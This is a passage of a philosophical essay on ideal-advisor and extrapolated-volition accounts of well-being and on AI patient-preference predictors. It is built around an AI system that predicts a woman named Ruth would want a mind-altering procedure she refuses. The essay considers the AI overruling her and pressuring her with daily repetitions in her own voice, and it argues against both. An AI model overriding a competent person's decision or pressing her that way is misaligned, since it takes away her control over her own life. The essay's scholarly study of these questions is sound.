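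This objection does bear on whether the advisor is Ruth. On a psychological view, desires and traits are a large part of what would connect the two, and the chameleon has no fixed desires or traits. An advisor who keeps Ruth's devotion to her pupils is recognizably Ruth, but she isn't impartial between the classroom and the clinic. An advisor without that devotion may be impartial, but it is unclear why she should count as Ruth's advisor rather than her neighbour's. (Animalists could still call the chameleon Ruth, but they would also have to explain why she prefers one life to the other.)

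Norlin thinks Rosati has shown that the idea of an ideal advisor is very hard to work out, but not that such an advisor is impossible. On a small scale, people can already appreciate lives they wouldn't want. A contented mother can remember why she loved being single without wanting to go back, and good novelists understand characters they would hate to be. An advisor with a settled character might appreciate many lives in this second-hand way, if memory and imagination are good enough for judging those lives.

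### Living every life first

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) bases two of his four main objections to such accounts on the claims that nobody can properly judge certain lives without living them, and that living one life can make it impossible to experience another without bias. For example, an advisor who wanted to compare all her possible first kisses could have only one of them as a first kiss, because by the second she would already have kissed someone.

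Sobel thinks the most plausible solution is amnesia. The advisor lives one life, forgets it before living the next, and gets all her memories back at the end. But suddenly remembering a life may be very different from living it. An advisor who recalls Ruth's years in the classroom also remembers having been a posthuman, so she may be unable to feel again why teaching was enough for Ruth.

Sobel also suspects that the process could drive the advisor insane. Requiring the advisor to be sane might not solve the problem. A mind that could calmly absorb ten thousand lives might not be much like a 45-year-old teacher's, and as Muehlhauser and Williamson explain, perhaps anyone similar enough to Ruth to set the standard for her good would go insane. The requirement would then leave Ruth with no suitable advisor.

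Another of the four, which Sobel calls "too many voices", doesn't depend on amnesia. People's outlooks change over time, so extrapolating from Ruth at 25, 45 and 60 could produce three advisors who disagree. Picking one would be arbitrary. Combining their views would require a rule for weighing their preferences against each other, and the three might not agree on that rule. The AI system started from Ruth at 45 because that was her age when the clinic made its offer.

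These objections are most serious for someone who wants a definition of a person's good. If Ruth's good just is whatever her advisor wants for her, an advisor who has gone mad could make something terrible good for Ruth, and several advisors who disagree leave her with no settled good. Someone who only wants a rough guide can tolerate more error, since people choose careers and spouses without living through the alternatives, and some choose well.

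### An advisor used to better things

Sobel's final objection is that an advisor who has experienced perfection might decide that her ordinary self is so limited that she would be better off dead. Muehlhauser and Williamson compare this to how we might see our own lives after an accident that caused severe mental damage. We might be so struck by how much worse life had become that we couldn't judge how good it was in itself.

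Ruth's advisor can recommend the procedure instead of death, but her advice could still rest on the same mistake. If she thinks a thousand times faster than any human, Ruth's evening with a novel may look to her the way an evening spent sounding out a single sentence would look to Ruth. She may pity Ruth as if Ruth's mind were damaged. But Ruth has never had a faster mind, so she has no better evenings to remember or miss. A wine expert may know far more about wine than his friends and no longer enjoy cheap wine, but his disgust isn't evidence that they don't enjoy it.

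Railton requires the advisor to be free of cognitive error, and he could reply that this would correct her pity. If she has confused how far Ruth's life falls short of her own with how good it is for Ruth, she would see the error once she was thinking properly. But she may know precisely how much Ruth enjoys the novel and still not want that kind of enjoyment for anyone. Full information and good reasoning don't exclude such a preference, so on Railton's account it would help determine what was good for Ruth.

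The AI system could check for this bias by asking the same advisor about another Ruth, whose marriage was miserable and whose pupils bored her. If the advisor recommended the procedure just as strongly for both women, her advice would depend very little on how their lives were going. This might be because the enhanced life is better than any human life, happy or unhappy, or because all human lives look equally small to the advisor. To help separate these explanations, the system could consult an advisor who thought only twice as fast as Ruth. If she also recommended the procedure for Ruth, the advice would be less likely to come from comparing Ruth's life with a vastly greater one.

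The judgment that Ruth would be "better off enhanced" may also be close to the judgment that she would be "better off dead." If losing all her attachments would be about as bad for her as dying, then an advisor who recommends a procedure that removes them is recommending something close to death, however impressive the enhanced woman would be.

### A parliament of Ruths

Muehlhauser and Williamson accept that this last objection may still apply to Personal CEV, but they think a parliament of extrapolated selves can avoid the other three. Voting and trading would combine the voices, and nobody would need amnesia because each member lives only one life. The procedure can also tolerate some errors because it only has to inform an AI, whereas ideal advisor theorists need an unambiguous and plausible answer in every case because they are saying what it is for something to be good for a person.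 Muehlhauser and Williamson say they would consider themselves better informed about their values if they knew how their own parliaments had voted.

That seems reasonable, but each member may overvalue or undervalue parts of her own life, because she has not experienced the other lives. A Ruth who had only ever taught and a Ruth who had been enhanced would each know one of the two lives far better than the other. The choice of members could also determine the result. Muehlhauser and Williamson worry that if most of the lives someone could lead would drive her insane, picking members at random might produce "a vote by the mad".

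Ruth's parliament could have this problem even if everyone in it were sane. Suppose 90% of the enhanced members would vote for the procedure and 90% of the unenhanced members would vote against it. A parliament with seventy enhanced members and thirty unenhanced ones would approve the procedure by 66 votes to 34. With thirty enhanced members and seventy unenhanced ones, it would reject the procedure by the same margin. So whoever allocated seats between the two groups would in effect decide about the clinic.

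Taking account of how strongly each member felt wouldn't solve this. Muehlhauser and Williamson point out that even if we could put numbers on the preferences of someone's different selves, it is unclear how to compare them across selves. If an enhanced member gave the procedure a million points and an unenhanced member gave her marriage a hundred, the enhanced member might care far more, or she might just be using a bigger scale.

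Vote trading creates another difficulty. A member with no strong views about the clinic might vote for it in return for support on where Ruth should live. Such trades may be a fair way to divide power between people with different interests, but a traded vote isn't much evidence of what is good for Ruth.

Muehlhauser and Williamson ask the parliament only to inform, so they give up the claim that made ideal advisors so threatening to Ruth. A vote against her doesn't by itself make her mistaken about her own good. It gives her a report from a source that may know a great deal, and she can ask how the system chose the parliament's members before deciding how much weight to give the report.

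### Why idealize at all

In 2005, the philosopher David Enoch asked why subjectivists, who hold that things are good for a person because she wants them, should consult an ideal self. Sobel retells Enoch's comparison with a watch. Charging a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a charged watch is more likely to show it correctly. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be no such reason to charge it. For subjectivists, desires determine what is good for a person, as that watch would determine the time. But correcting those desires seems to presuppose something independent for them to get right.

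Subjectivists could answer that corrected desires fit better with what we already believe is good for people. Enoch thinks this is ad hoc unless they have a further reason for the correction. He exempts from this objection subjectivists who openly set out to revise the ordinary idea of value, and Sobel notes that many of the best-known ones do this.

Loeb (1995) had already suggested a deeper reason for the trouble. He thinks full-information theories appeal to us because they seem to fit two powerful intuitions, one about motivation and one about knowledge, but he argues that no single theory can do justice to both. The two conflict in Ruth's case, because an advisor who remains much like her is more likely to give advice that moves her but knows less about what life is like after the procedure.

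In 2009, Sobel defended idealizing against Enoch, despite his own earlier objections to full information. He argues that we have reason to give people an accurate understanding of what their options would be like, because otherwise their desires aren't really for those options. For example, a woman may want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. In one sense she wants to marry him, but the marriage she wants is the one she falsely imagines. A desire that would survive an accurate picture of the marriage is more genuinely a desire for that marriage, so subjectivists can give it special authority without relying on an independent standard of what is good for her.

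Sobel compares this to testing which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might cleanse her palate between flavours and change the order in which she tastes them. They can choose these precautions without knowing which flavour will win, so they aren't rigging the test to confirm what they already believe. Sobel also thinks such tests needn't alienate people from their own good. If you would like butter pecan once you tried it, it suits you, even if you don't want any now. Only a very odd person would refuse to ask locals about restaurants because informed desires seemed alien to her.

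Sobel's argument justifies much smaller changes than the AI system made to its model of Ruth. Butter pecan suits someone because of the tastes she already has. If Ruth would like the procedure only after the clinic gave her a new mind, her liking it then doesn't show that it suits her now. Sobel's reason for idealizing supports correcting her understanding of the procedure, but not replacing the interests she judges it by.

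Philosophers also disagree about how much correction she needs. Sobel says Bernard Williams, who offered a similar account of reasons for action, required only that people avoid false beliefs. By that standard, Ruth's refusal would probably stand, since it doesn't rest on a basic factual mistake. David Lewis required completely accurate powers of imagination. Ruth lacks those because she can't imagine thinking a thousand times faster, and perhaps nobody can without doing it.

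Sobel's two papers are in tension. In the later one, from 2009, he says that an idealization loses this rationale if it can't promise a perfect forecast of what the options would be like. In the earlier one he had argued that a perfect forecast covering all the lives someone could lead may be impossible, and in 2009 he lists this among several serious criticisms he hasn't answered. He still regards informed desire accounts as the most plausible ones available. But a perfect forecast is hardest to get for choices like Ruth's. Enoch wasn't persuaded by the defence, and titled his reply *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

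Other philosophers have tried to do without the ideal self. Donald Hubin relies on a person's actual intrinsic desires, the things she wants for their own sake. On his view, disappointment with something you thought you wanted is a sign that you never had an intrinsic desire for it. In *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, Noggle holds that the standards for judging a person's life mustn't be completely alien to her own ends, and he gives priority to the desires with which she identifies most. Both views seem to favour Ruth, whose marriage and classroom are among the things most central to her. But Enoch asks why, on these views, some of a person's desires should count and others not, a question much like the one he puts to the idealizers.

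Murphy concludes that desire theorists should drop the appeal to idealized information, because the usual arguments don't justify it. Dorsey thinks subjectivists do have to idealize people's attitudes, but in a different way than most of them have in mind. If Murphy is right, the extrapolated self's wish can't make the procedure good for Ruth, though she might still learn something from that wish.

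### Choosing whom to listen to

In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith concluded that people must partly choose which of their hypothetical selves to heed. He had been attracted to the view that what someone should value depends on what an idealized version of her would value, but he objected that an enormous number of versions are possible and the view needs a way to pick out the right one.

He considers three ways of doing this. The first is to find a procedure that is best regardless of what the person thinks of it. Full information is the most promising candidate, but a being who had it would be more like a god than a well-read friend. Knowing all the facts also would not be enough for someone to settle a conflict between two things she wants for their own sake.

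One way to choose a procedure for idealizing a person is to use the one she now prefers. But she may be torn between procedures, or prefer one she would regret choosing if she understood it better. Another is to use the procedure she would choose if she were idealized, but this is circular unless we have already specified how to idealize her. It also isn't enough that the person a procedure produces would approve of it, because a brainwasher could easily produce that approval.

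Carlsmith still finds it useful to consult imaginary selves, especially ones he can understand. He thinks people can make mistakes about how to get what they already value, and that agreement among nearly all the plausible versions of someone is worth taking seriously. But if his idealized self turned out to be a monster, he could reject that self's values. That he would hold them under certain conditions is one more fact about him, and he would have to decide how to respond to it.

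Ruth can welcome this conclusion because it lets her hear what her extrapolated self wants and still refuse. But it also seems to let her consult only the versions of herself who agree with her. She could partly guard against this by deciding which kind of self to trust before she knew what any of them wanted. She might trust one who had read everything and lost her fear of operations, but who thought at human speed and still remembered why she liked teaching.

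Ruth also has more to lose by deferring than someone who is unsure of her own values, because she would be risking a marriage and a career that she is confident are worth having. An undecided person might welcome almost any thoughtful advisor, but Ruth could reasonably insist that any advisor convince her before anyone acted on the advice. This would also fit Rosati's requirement, because the advisor would have to find reasons that connect with what Ruth cares about.

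Ruth would find the advice much harder to dismiss if it came from a version of herself that she had chosen to trust, and if that version could explain why it wanted the procedure for her. So far, the AI system has told her only that some better-informed version of her would want the procedure, without saying how fast that version thinks or whether it still enjoys novels.

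## Whether authority depends on being the same person

Ruth can ask how fast her advisor thinks without having a theory of identity, but the refuser's argument needs one because it assumes that only Ruth's own wishes have authority over her. That premise gets some of its appeal from a common view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that I seem justified in feeling special concern for a future person only if he will be me. But even if concern depends on identity in this way, authority needn't. Ruth should probably take the tablets her doctor prescribes, even though the doctor is a different person.

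### Advice, decisions and a person's good

Identity adds nothing to evidential authority. The doctor has this authority because she knows about tablets. Suppose the AI system had mixed up its files and extrapolated the self it called Ruth from a scan of another woman. If that self had correctly predicted for ten years which books, holidays and colleagues Ruth would like, Ruth would have good reason to keep listening to it. A concussed Ruth is still Ruth, but nobody should rely on her advice until she recovers.

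Representative authority seemed to be the best case for the premise. But being Ruth isn't enough, since Ruth at nineteen was Ruth too and can't decide for her now. Being Ruth isn't strictly necessary either. If Ruth signs a power of attorney, her lawyer can sell her house, and the sale binds Ruth as if she had made it herself. In each case, we have to ask what the actual person has done. She can decide, or she can appoint someone to decide for her. She hasn't appointed her extrapolated self, and if she did, the appointment would work just as well for a stranger. (As White argued, though, no agent can make her expressive choices for her.)

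An extrapolated self has constitutive authority over Ruth only if its wishes help to make things good for her. Ideal advisor theorists usually talk about what she herself would want if she knew more. Taken literally, this gives no answer if the changes would end her existence, because she wouldn't be there to want anything. But they could talk instead about what would be wanted by someone who started with Ruth's concerns and corrected them. Suppose the clinic makes an exact duplicate of Ruth this morning and tells it that she is allergic to the anaesthetic. The duplicate isn't Ruth, but its wish that she avoid the anaesthetic has as much to do with her good as if she had done the same reasoning herself. Suppose instead that a brain injury leaves Ruth with no interest except counting gravel. Animalists will say that the gravel-counter is Ruth, but the gravel-counter's wishes don't determine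 what is good for the teacher Ruth was before the injury. So the wish has to develop from what the actual Ruth cares about, much as Rosati required, and a numerically identical self can fail to meet this condition.

| Kind of authority | If the extrapolated self is Ruth | If the extrapolated self is someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | As much as its knowledge of her and her options supports | The same |
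| Representative | None, unless Ruth adopts its wish or appoints it | The same |
| Constitutive | Possible, if its wish grows out of her concerns | Possible on the same condition, once the theory no longer requires the advisor to be Ruth |

### Direct control

Ruth still seems to have a special say over her own life, and identity was supposed to explain why. In *The practical importance of personal identity*, Doepke considers another explanation. He generalizes Parfit's argument about survival and suggests that the importance we give to identity belongs instead to direct control, which we exercise through the will. Ruth can raise her own arm just by deciding to, but she has to ask her husband to raise his. According to Doepke, people have special concern and responsibility for themselves because they can ordinarily control only themselves in this way. Thought experiments about amnesia and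 replication seem to show that direct control and identity could occur separately, in which case the practical question is whom we control directly.

Ruth's extrapolated self can't carry out the decision it favours and won't have to live with the result. Ruth receives its wish as a report, much like a letter from an aunt. Even Ruth at 46 is more closely involved, because she can finish what Ruth starts today.

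Direct control can't be the whole source of authority, though. If the clinic fitted an implant that let the simulation directly control Ruth's hand, nobody would think this entitled the simulation to sign her consent form. Doepke's proposal helps explain why the decision normally falls to Ruth, but it doesn't show why others must respect what she decides.

Doepke argues that theories of identity still matter because our beliefs about which things we are determine what we can will, and affect what we fear and feel responsible for. (In a later book, *The Kinds of Things*, he develops his own account against the tradition that produced Parfit's.) If Ruth believes she is an animal, she can't sincerely intend to teach Year 9 from inside a computer. She can only intend that something else will teach them. So her belief that the successor "wouldn't be me" limits what she can choose, even if no deep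 fact supports it. An AI system trying to change her mind might therefore do well to start with her beliefs about identity.

### Whether she could come to agree

Doctors sometimes want to overrule a patient even when nobody doubts that he is still the same person. This is paternalism, which means interfering with someone against their wishes for their own good. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe (2023) argues that it matters whose standards are used to judge the patient mistaken. If a doctor gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness because most of society thinks the patient's religion is false, the doctor is judging him by other people's values, which Ben-Moshe calls external paternalism.

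Ben-Moshe's example of internal paternalism is Mr R., a 42-year-old man paralysed from the neck down after a riding accident. A few days later, he asks his doctors to disconnect his ventilator. Two years earlier, he had told his wife that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. An intern who wants to refuse the request can appeal to the values Mr R. has long lived by, or to those he would have if he were more imaginative or more consistent. Ben-Moshe thinks appealing to these values is easier to justify than imposing society's values on him.

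Ben-Moshe also considers the objection that someone who receives unwanted treatment may not care that an ideal version of her would have approved, and may resent that version's values as much as a stranger's. He replies that it matters whether she could come to recognize the ideal self's authority by deliberating from her current values. He borrows this from Bernard Williams, who held that someone has a reason to act only if sound deliberation could lead her to that action from her existing motives. A change of mind caused by a blow to the head or a nonrational conversion doesn't count. If deliberation could never lead her to recognize the ideal self's authority, Ben-Moshe advises caution, because that self's values would be as unrecognizable to her as society's.

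Ben-Moshe also thinks that if Mr R. has talked things through over a long period and still wants to die, his doctors should accept that this may be what he really values. On this view, a paternalist who kept insisting on a truer self would be making a mistake or engaging in "mere bluff".

Ruth seems to have reached that point already. She isn't in shock, and her refusal fits the life she has chosen. Her extrapolated self is also much more drastic than Ben-Moshe's idealization, which he calls "very modest" because the ideal self is just the current self with more imagination or more coherent values. If Ruth could recognize her extrapolated self's authority only after the procedure, the procedure would be acting like the blow on the head. The intern also proposes only to leave a ventilator running so Mr R. can go on thinking about his decision, whereas the clinic would alter the mind Ruth thinks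 with.

The test is weak because it requires only that Ruth "could" come to recognize her extrapolated self's authority. The AI system predicts that she would want the procedure after enough reflection. If fifty years of reading and argument count as deliberation, she could meet that requirement, and a test that seemed to protect her would help to justify overruling her. Ben-Moshe adds that an ideal self has the authority to approve of the interference partly because it would endorse deferring to itself, which is somewhat circular. The actual Ruth hasn't agreed to defer to anyone, and predicting that she would doesn't help here any more than it did with the £500 debt.

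Ben-Moshe allows that the risks of internal paternalism in medicine may outweigh its benefits, and he doesn't claim to have justified it in practice. His test makes a more convincing case for ruling out some interference than for permitting the rest. If Ruth could never come to accept the extrapolated self's reasons, that is a strong reason not to act on them. If she could, the system should try to persuade her.

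### Models that speak for a patient

Researchers are already trying to predict what particular patients would want, to help the surrogates who decide for them. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits substituted judgment, the standard that surrogates follow, into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should act on the answer. Surrogates' accuracy on the factual question rarely exceeds 68%, even when they are close relatives, according to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025).

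In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a Patient Preference Predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that researchers would survey large numbers of people about hypothetical treatments and record characteristics such as age, education and religion. A statistical model would then estimate what a patient with similar characteristics would prefer. Critics objected that a guess based on a patient's demographic group doesn't respect her as an individual.

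*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) defends a personalized version, the P4. Developers would fine-tune a large language model on the patient's emails, medical records, interviews or social media posts. Relatives and doctors could then ask this "digital psychological twin" what the patient would want. Earp and colleagues haven't yet finished and formally tested such a system, and they want it to support human decision-makers, who would remain responsible.

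Starke and colleagues tested something similar in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), using survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, another used information that health records are likely to contain, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' own partners, with an accuracy of up to 70.6%. That is only slightly better than good surrogates, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how common each answer was. If 70% of a group wanted resuscitation, predicting yes for everybody would be right 70% of the time.

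Earp and colleagues also cite a more impressive result from Park and his co-authors, who used two-hour interviews with about 1,000 people to build AI agents that imitated them. The agents reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. Earp and colleagues say that about 85% accuracy would be much better than most human surrogates achieve. But Park's 85% is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers. If people gave the same answer 80% of the time, for instance, the agents would match their answers only 68% of the time.

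Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) show in *Item-Mean Surrogates* that a model can score well on surveys by predicting the average answer to each question and ignoring the person. Across four datasets, this method scored 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100 higher than language models that had information about each person. In one dataset, it reached 92.6% of people's consistency with themselves, compared with 89.0% for the language model. The study didn't include Park's agents, so the result shows only why a figure like 85% should be compared with this method's score.

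Ahn and colleagues then measured how far each answer departed from the average. In a dataset where people had answered the same questions twice, 61.2% of this variation was stable. Most of the stable part was specific to the question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but likes coriander less. A person's own earlier answer to a question recovered 58% of this question-specific part, and the language model recovered about 10%. Using other models or richer descriptions of the person didn't close most of the gap. Fine-tuning, the method proposed for the P4, made the models worse at recovering the question-specific part in both datasets that allowed a before-and-after comparison.

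Ruth's refusal is her own answer to the question at issue, and it may be the kind of individual answer that these models tend to miss. A better system might not miss it, but extrapolated wishes are harder to check than ordinary preferences. Researchers can test a P4 by asking healthy people about hypothetical treatments and comparing their answers with its predictions, but they can't ask Ruth what she thinks after another fifty years of reflection. At best, they could test shorter forecasts, such as how a month's reading will change her opinions.

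### Whether a prediction can be her decision

In *It is not about autonomy*, Annoni (2024) argues that respecting a patient's autonomy means more than delivering the right treatment, even if a digital twin could predict the patient's choices perfectly. He also argues that extending agency beyond decisions people make for themselves would cause problems in ordinary clinical practice. In *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?* (2024), he says such tools could still be worth having because they honour a patient's unique identity and ease the burden on surrogates.

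Earp and his co-authors (2025) replied in the same journal. In their 2026 paper, they still present substituted judgment as a way to respect the autonomy a patient used to have, because it ties the decision to values she held then. That may be a good reason to follow the prediction, but Annoni seems right that it doesn't make the prediction her decision. If a waiter correctly guesses which fish Ruth was about to order and brings it to her, she still hasn't ordered it.

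The P4's aims may take its output even further from what the patient would say. The philosopher Schwan asked whether it should predict the choice she would make or the one that best fits her values. Earp and colleagues favor the one that fits her values, because they don't want to withhold intravenous drugs from a patient just because a morbid fear of needles would have made her refuse them. That is sensible for needles, but a system with the same aim could treat Ruth's suspicion of the clinic as another irrational fear. A commentary called *What you believe you want, may not be what the algorithm knows* (2023) had already warned that preference predictors raise the question of whether to overrule considered preferences, possibly even those of competent patients, though it doesn't recommend doing so.

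Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that if a patient's records show what she thought about a treatment, her relatives and doctors should read her original words rather than rely on a model fine-tuned on them. Fine-tuning loses the context, so a joke from years ago may count as much as a serious statement. If the records show nothing relevant, the model will fill the gap with patterns from the general population and may present them in her own style. Marchegiani proposes a Patient Preference Retriever instead, which would search the records for her statements for and against a treatment and show them word for word, with their dates and sources.

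This seems to underestimate how useful indirect clues can be. Ahn and colleagues also trained a fairly simple statistical model on the records behind the language models' descriptions, together with other people's answers to the same questions. It explained 9.00% of the variation around the average in one dataset and 15.35% in another, whereas the language models, which had no such answers to learn from, explained 4.44% and 5.28%. So the records contained useful clues even without the person's own answer. But the statistical model learned to interpret those clues from other people's answers, and Marchegiani thinks that kind of inference can't stand in for a patient's own values. Such an inference might still be good evidence.

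Permission matters too. In *Patient experience and psychologists' attitudes toward AI in psychological treatment*, psychologists considered digital twins of themselves that would talk to clients between sessions. Some would accept a twin if they could control what it said in their name, and others refused altogether. One psychologist said they couldn't take responsibility for the twin's advice. Patients could give permission in a similar way. Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion that a P4 should draft an advance directive for someone who can still correct and approve it. Once that person approved it, the directive would be theirs, even though the P4 drafted it.

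### Four rules for the AI system

One of several rules the AI system could apply to its prediction about Ruth is to stop extrapolating where she would no longer recognize the reasoning. Under this rule, the system could present her with an argument about a longer marriage, but it would drop a predicted wish to enjoy proofs that no human could follow.

This limits the advice to what Ruth can judge for herself, but it is hard to tell where the extrapolation should stop. Each simulated self may fully understand the next, so the system has to keep checking what the actual Ruth can follow, which depends partly on how well it explains things. The rule also excludes useful evidence. Suppose an extrapolated self who understood brain chemistry warned that the procedure would be agonizing. Ruth would want to know, even if she couldn't understand the chemistry. Yudkowsky's more lenient standard for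 "don't" would allow this warning, but only as an exception to the rule.

The system could instead weight each self by its connectedness to Ruth. The main support for this is Parfit's (1976) argument in *Lewis, Perry, and what matters* that what matters in survival, unlike identity, comes in degrees. In the earlier ten-step example, Ruth would have one vote, the self after three steps would have 0.51 and the tenth self would have 0.107, so Ruth would easily outvote either of them. But if the system ran ten versions of the tenth self, they would have 1.07 votes between them and could outvote her and send her to the clinic.

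Even with a limit on copies, the rule gives weight to the wrong selves. Ruth as she was last Tuesday is very closely connected to Ruth today but has nothing to teach her. A self who had learned a great deal would lose votes whenever learning changed her. Connectedness is more useful for judging a self's account of how Ruth's life feels to her.

A third rule, which follows Railton, is to ask only what the extrapolated self wants for Ruth as she is. If that self wants the procedure only for itself, the disagreement disappears. If it wants the procedure for her, the result depends on what "as she is" means. If the phrase means that her attachments stay fixed, the procedure has to benefit a woman who loves her classroom. A faster mind might still help her cure her husband's heart disease, but many other arguments for the procedure no longer apply. If the phrase means only that she starts from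 her present situation, the extrapolated self can want her to develop new attachments, and the rule allows the wish she objected to. On either reading, the extrapolated self may not care much about Ruth, and its wish doesn't give anyone permission to act.

The fourth rule treats the wish as information for Ruth, so nobody would need to settle whether the extrapolated self was Ruth. The system would tell her what it predicts, how confident it is and what it changed in its model of her. It could also borrow Marchegiani's idea and show Ruth her own past remarks for and against such a change. She could still hear a warning she didn't fully understand, but the decision would be hers, and her refusal would stand unless she changed her mind.

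Under this rule, Ruth would still have to judge how much the information is worth by asking how well the extrapolated self understands her life and what it wants for her. True information can also put pressure on people. If the system repeated its prediction every morning in Ruth's own voice, she might give in to get some peace. She should be able to ask for the reasons without the voice, or tell the system to drop the subject. The rule also allows her to make a serious mistake, but so does any doctor who accepts a competent patient's refusal.

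It fails completely if Ruth can no longer use the information. Suppose a stroke leaves her unable to make decisions, and the clinic offers the procedure to restore her mind and improve it enormously. Under substituted judgment, the system should try to work out what Ruth would have decided, not what her extrapolated self wants. Her earlier refusal is strong evidence, but she gave it when she was healthy and had a marriage and a job to protect. She might also have changed her mind. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care in unpredictable ways. Ruth's husband might reasonably conclude that she had refused a different offer.
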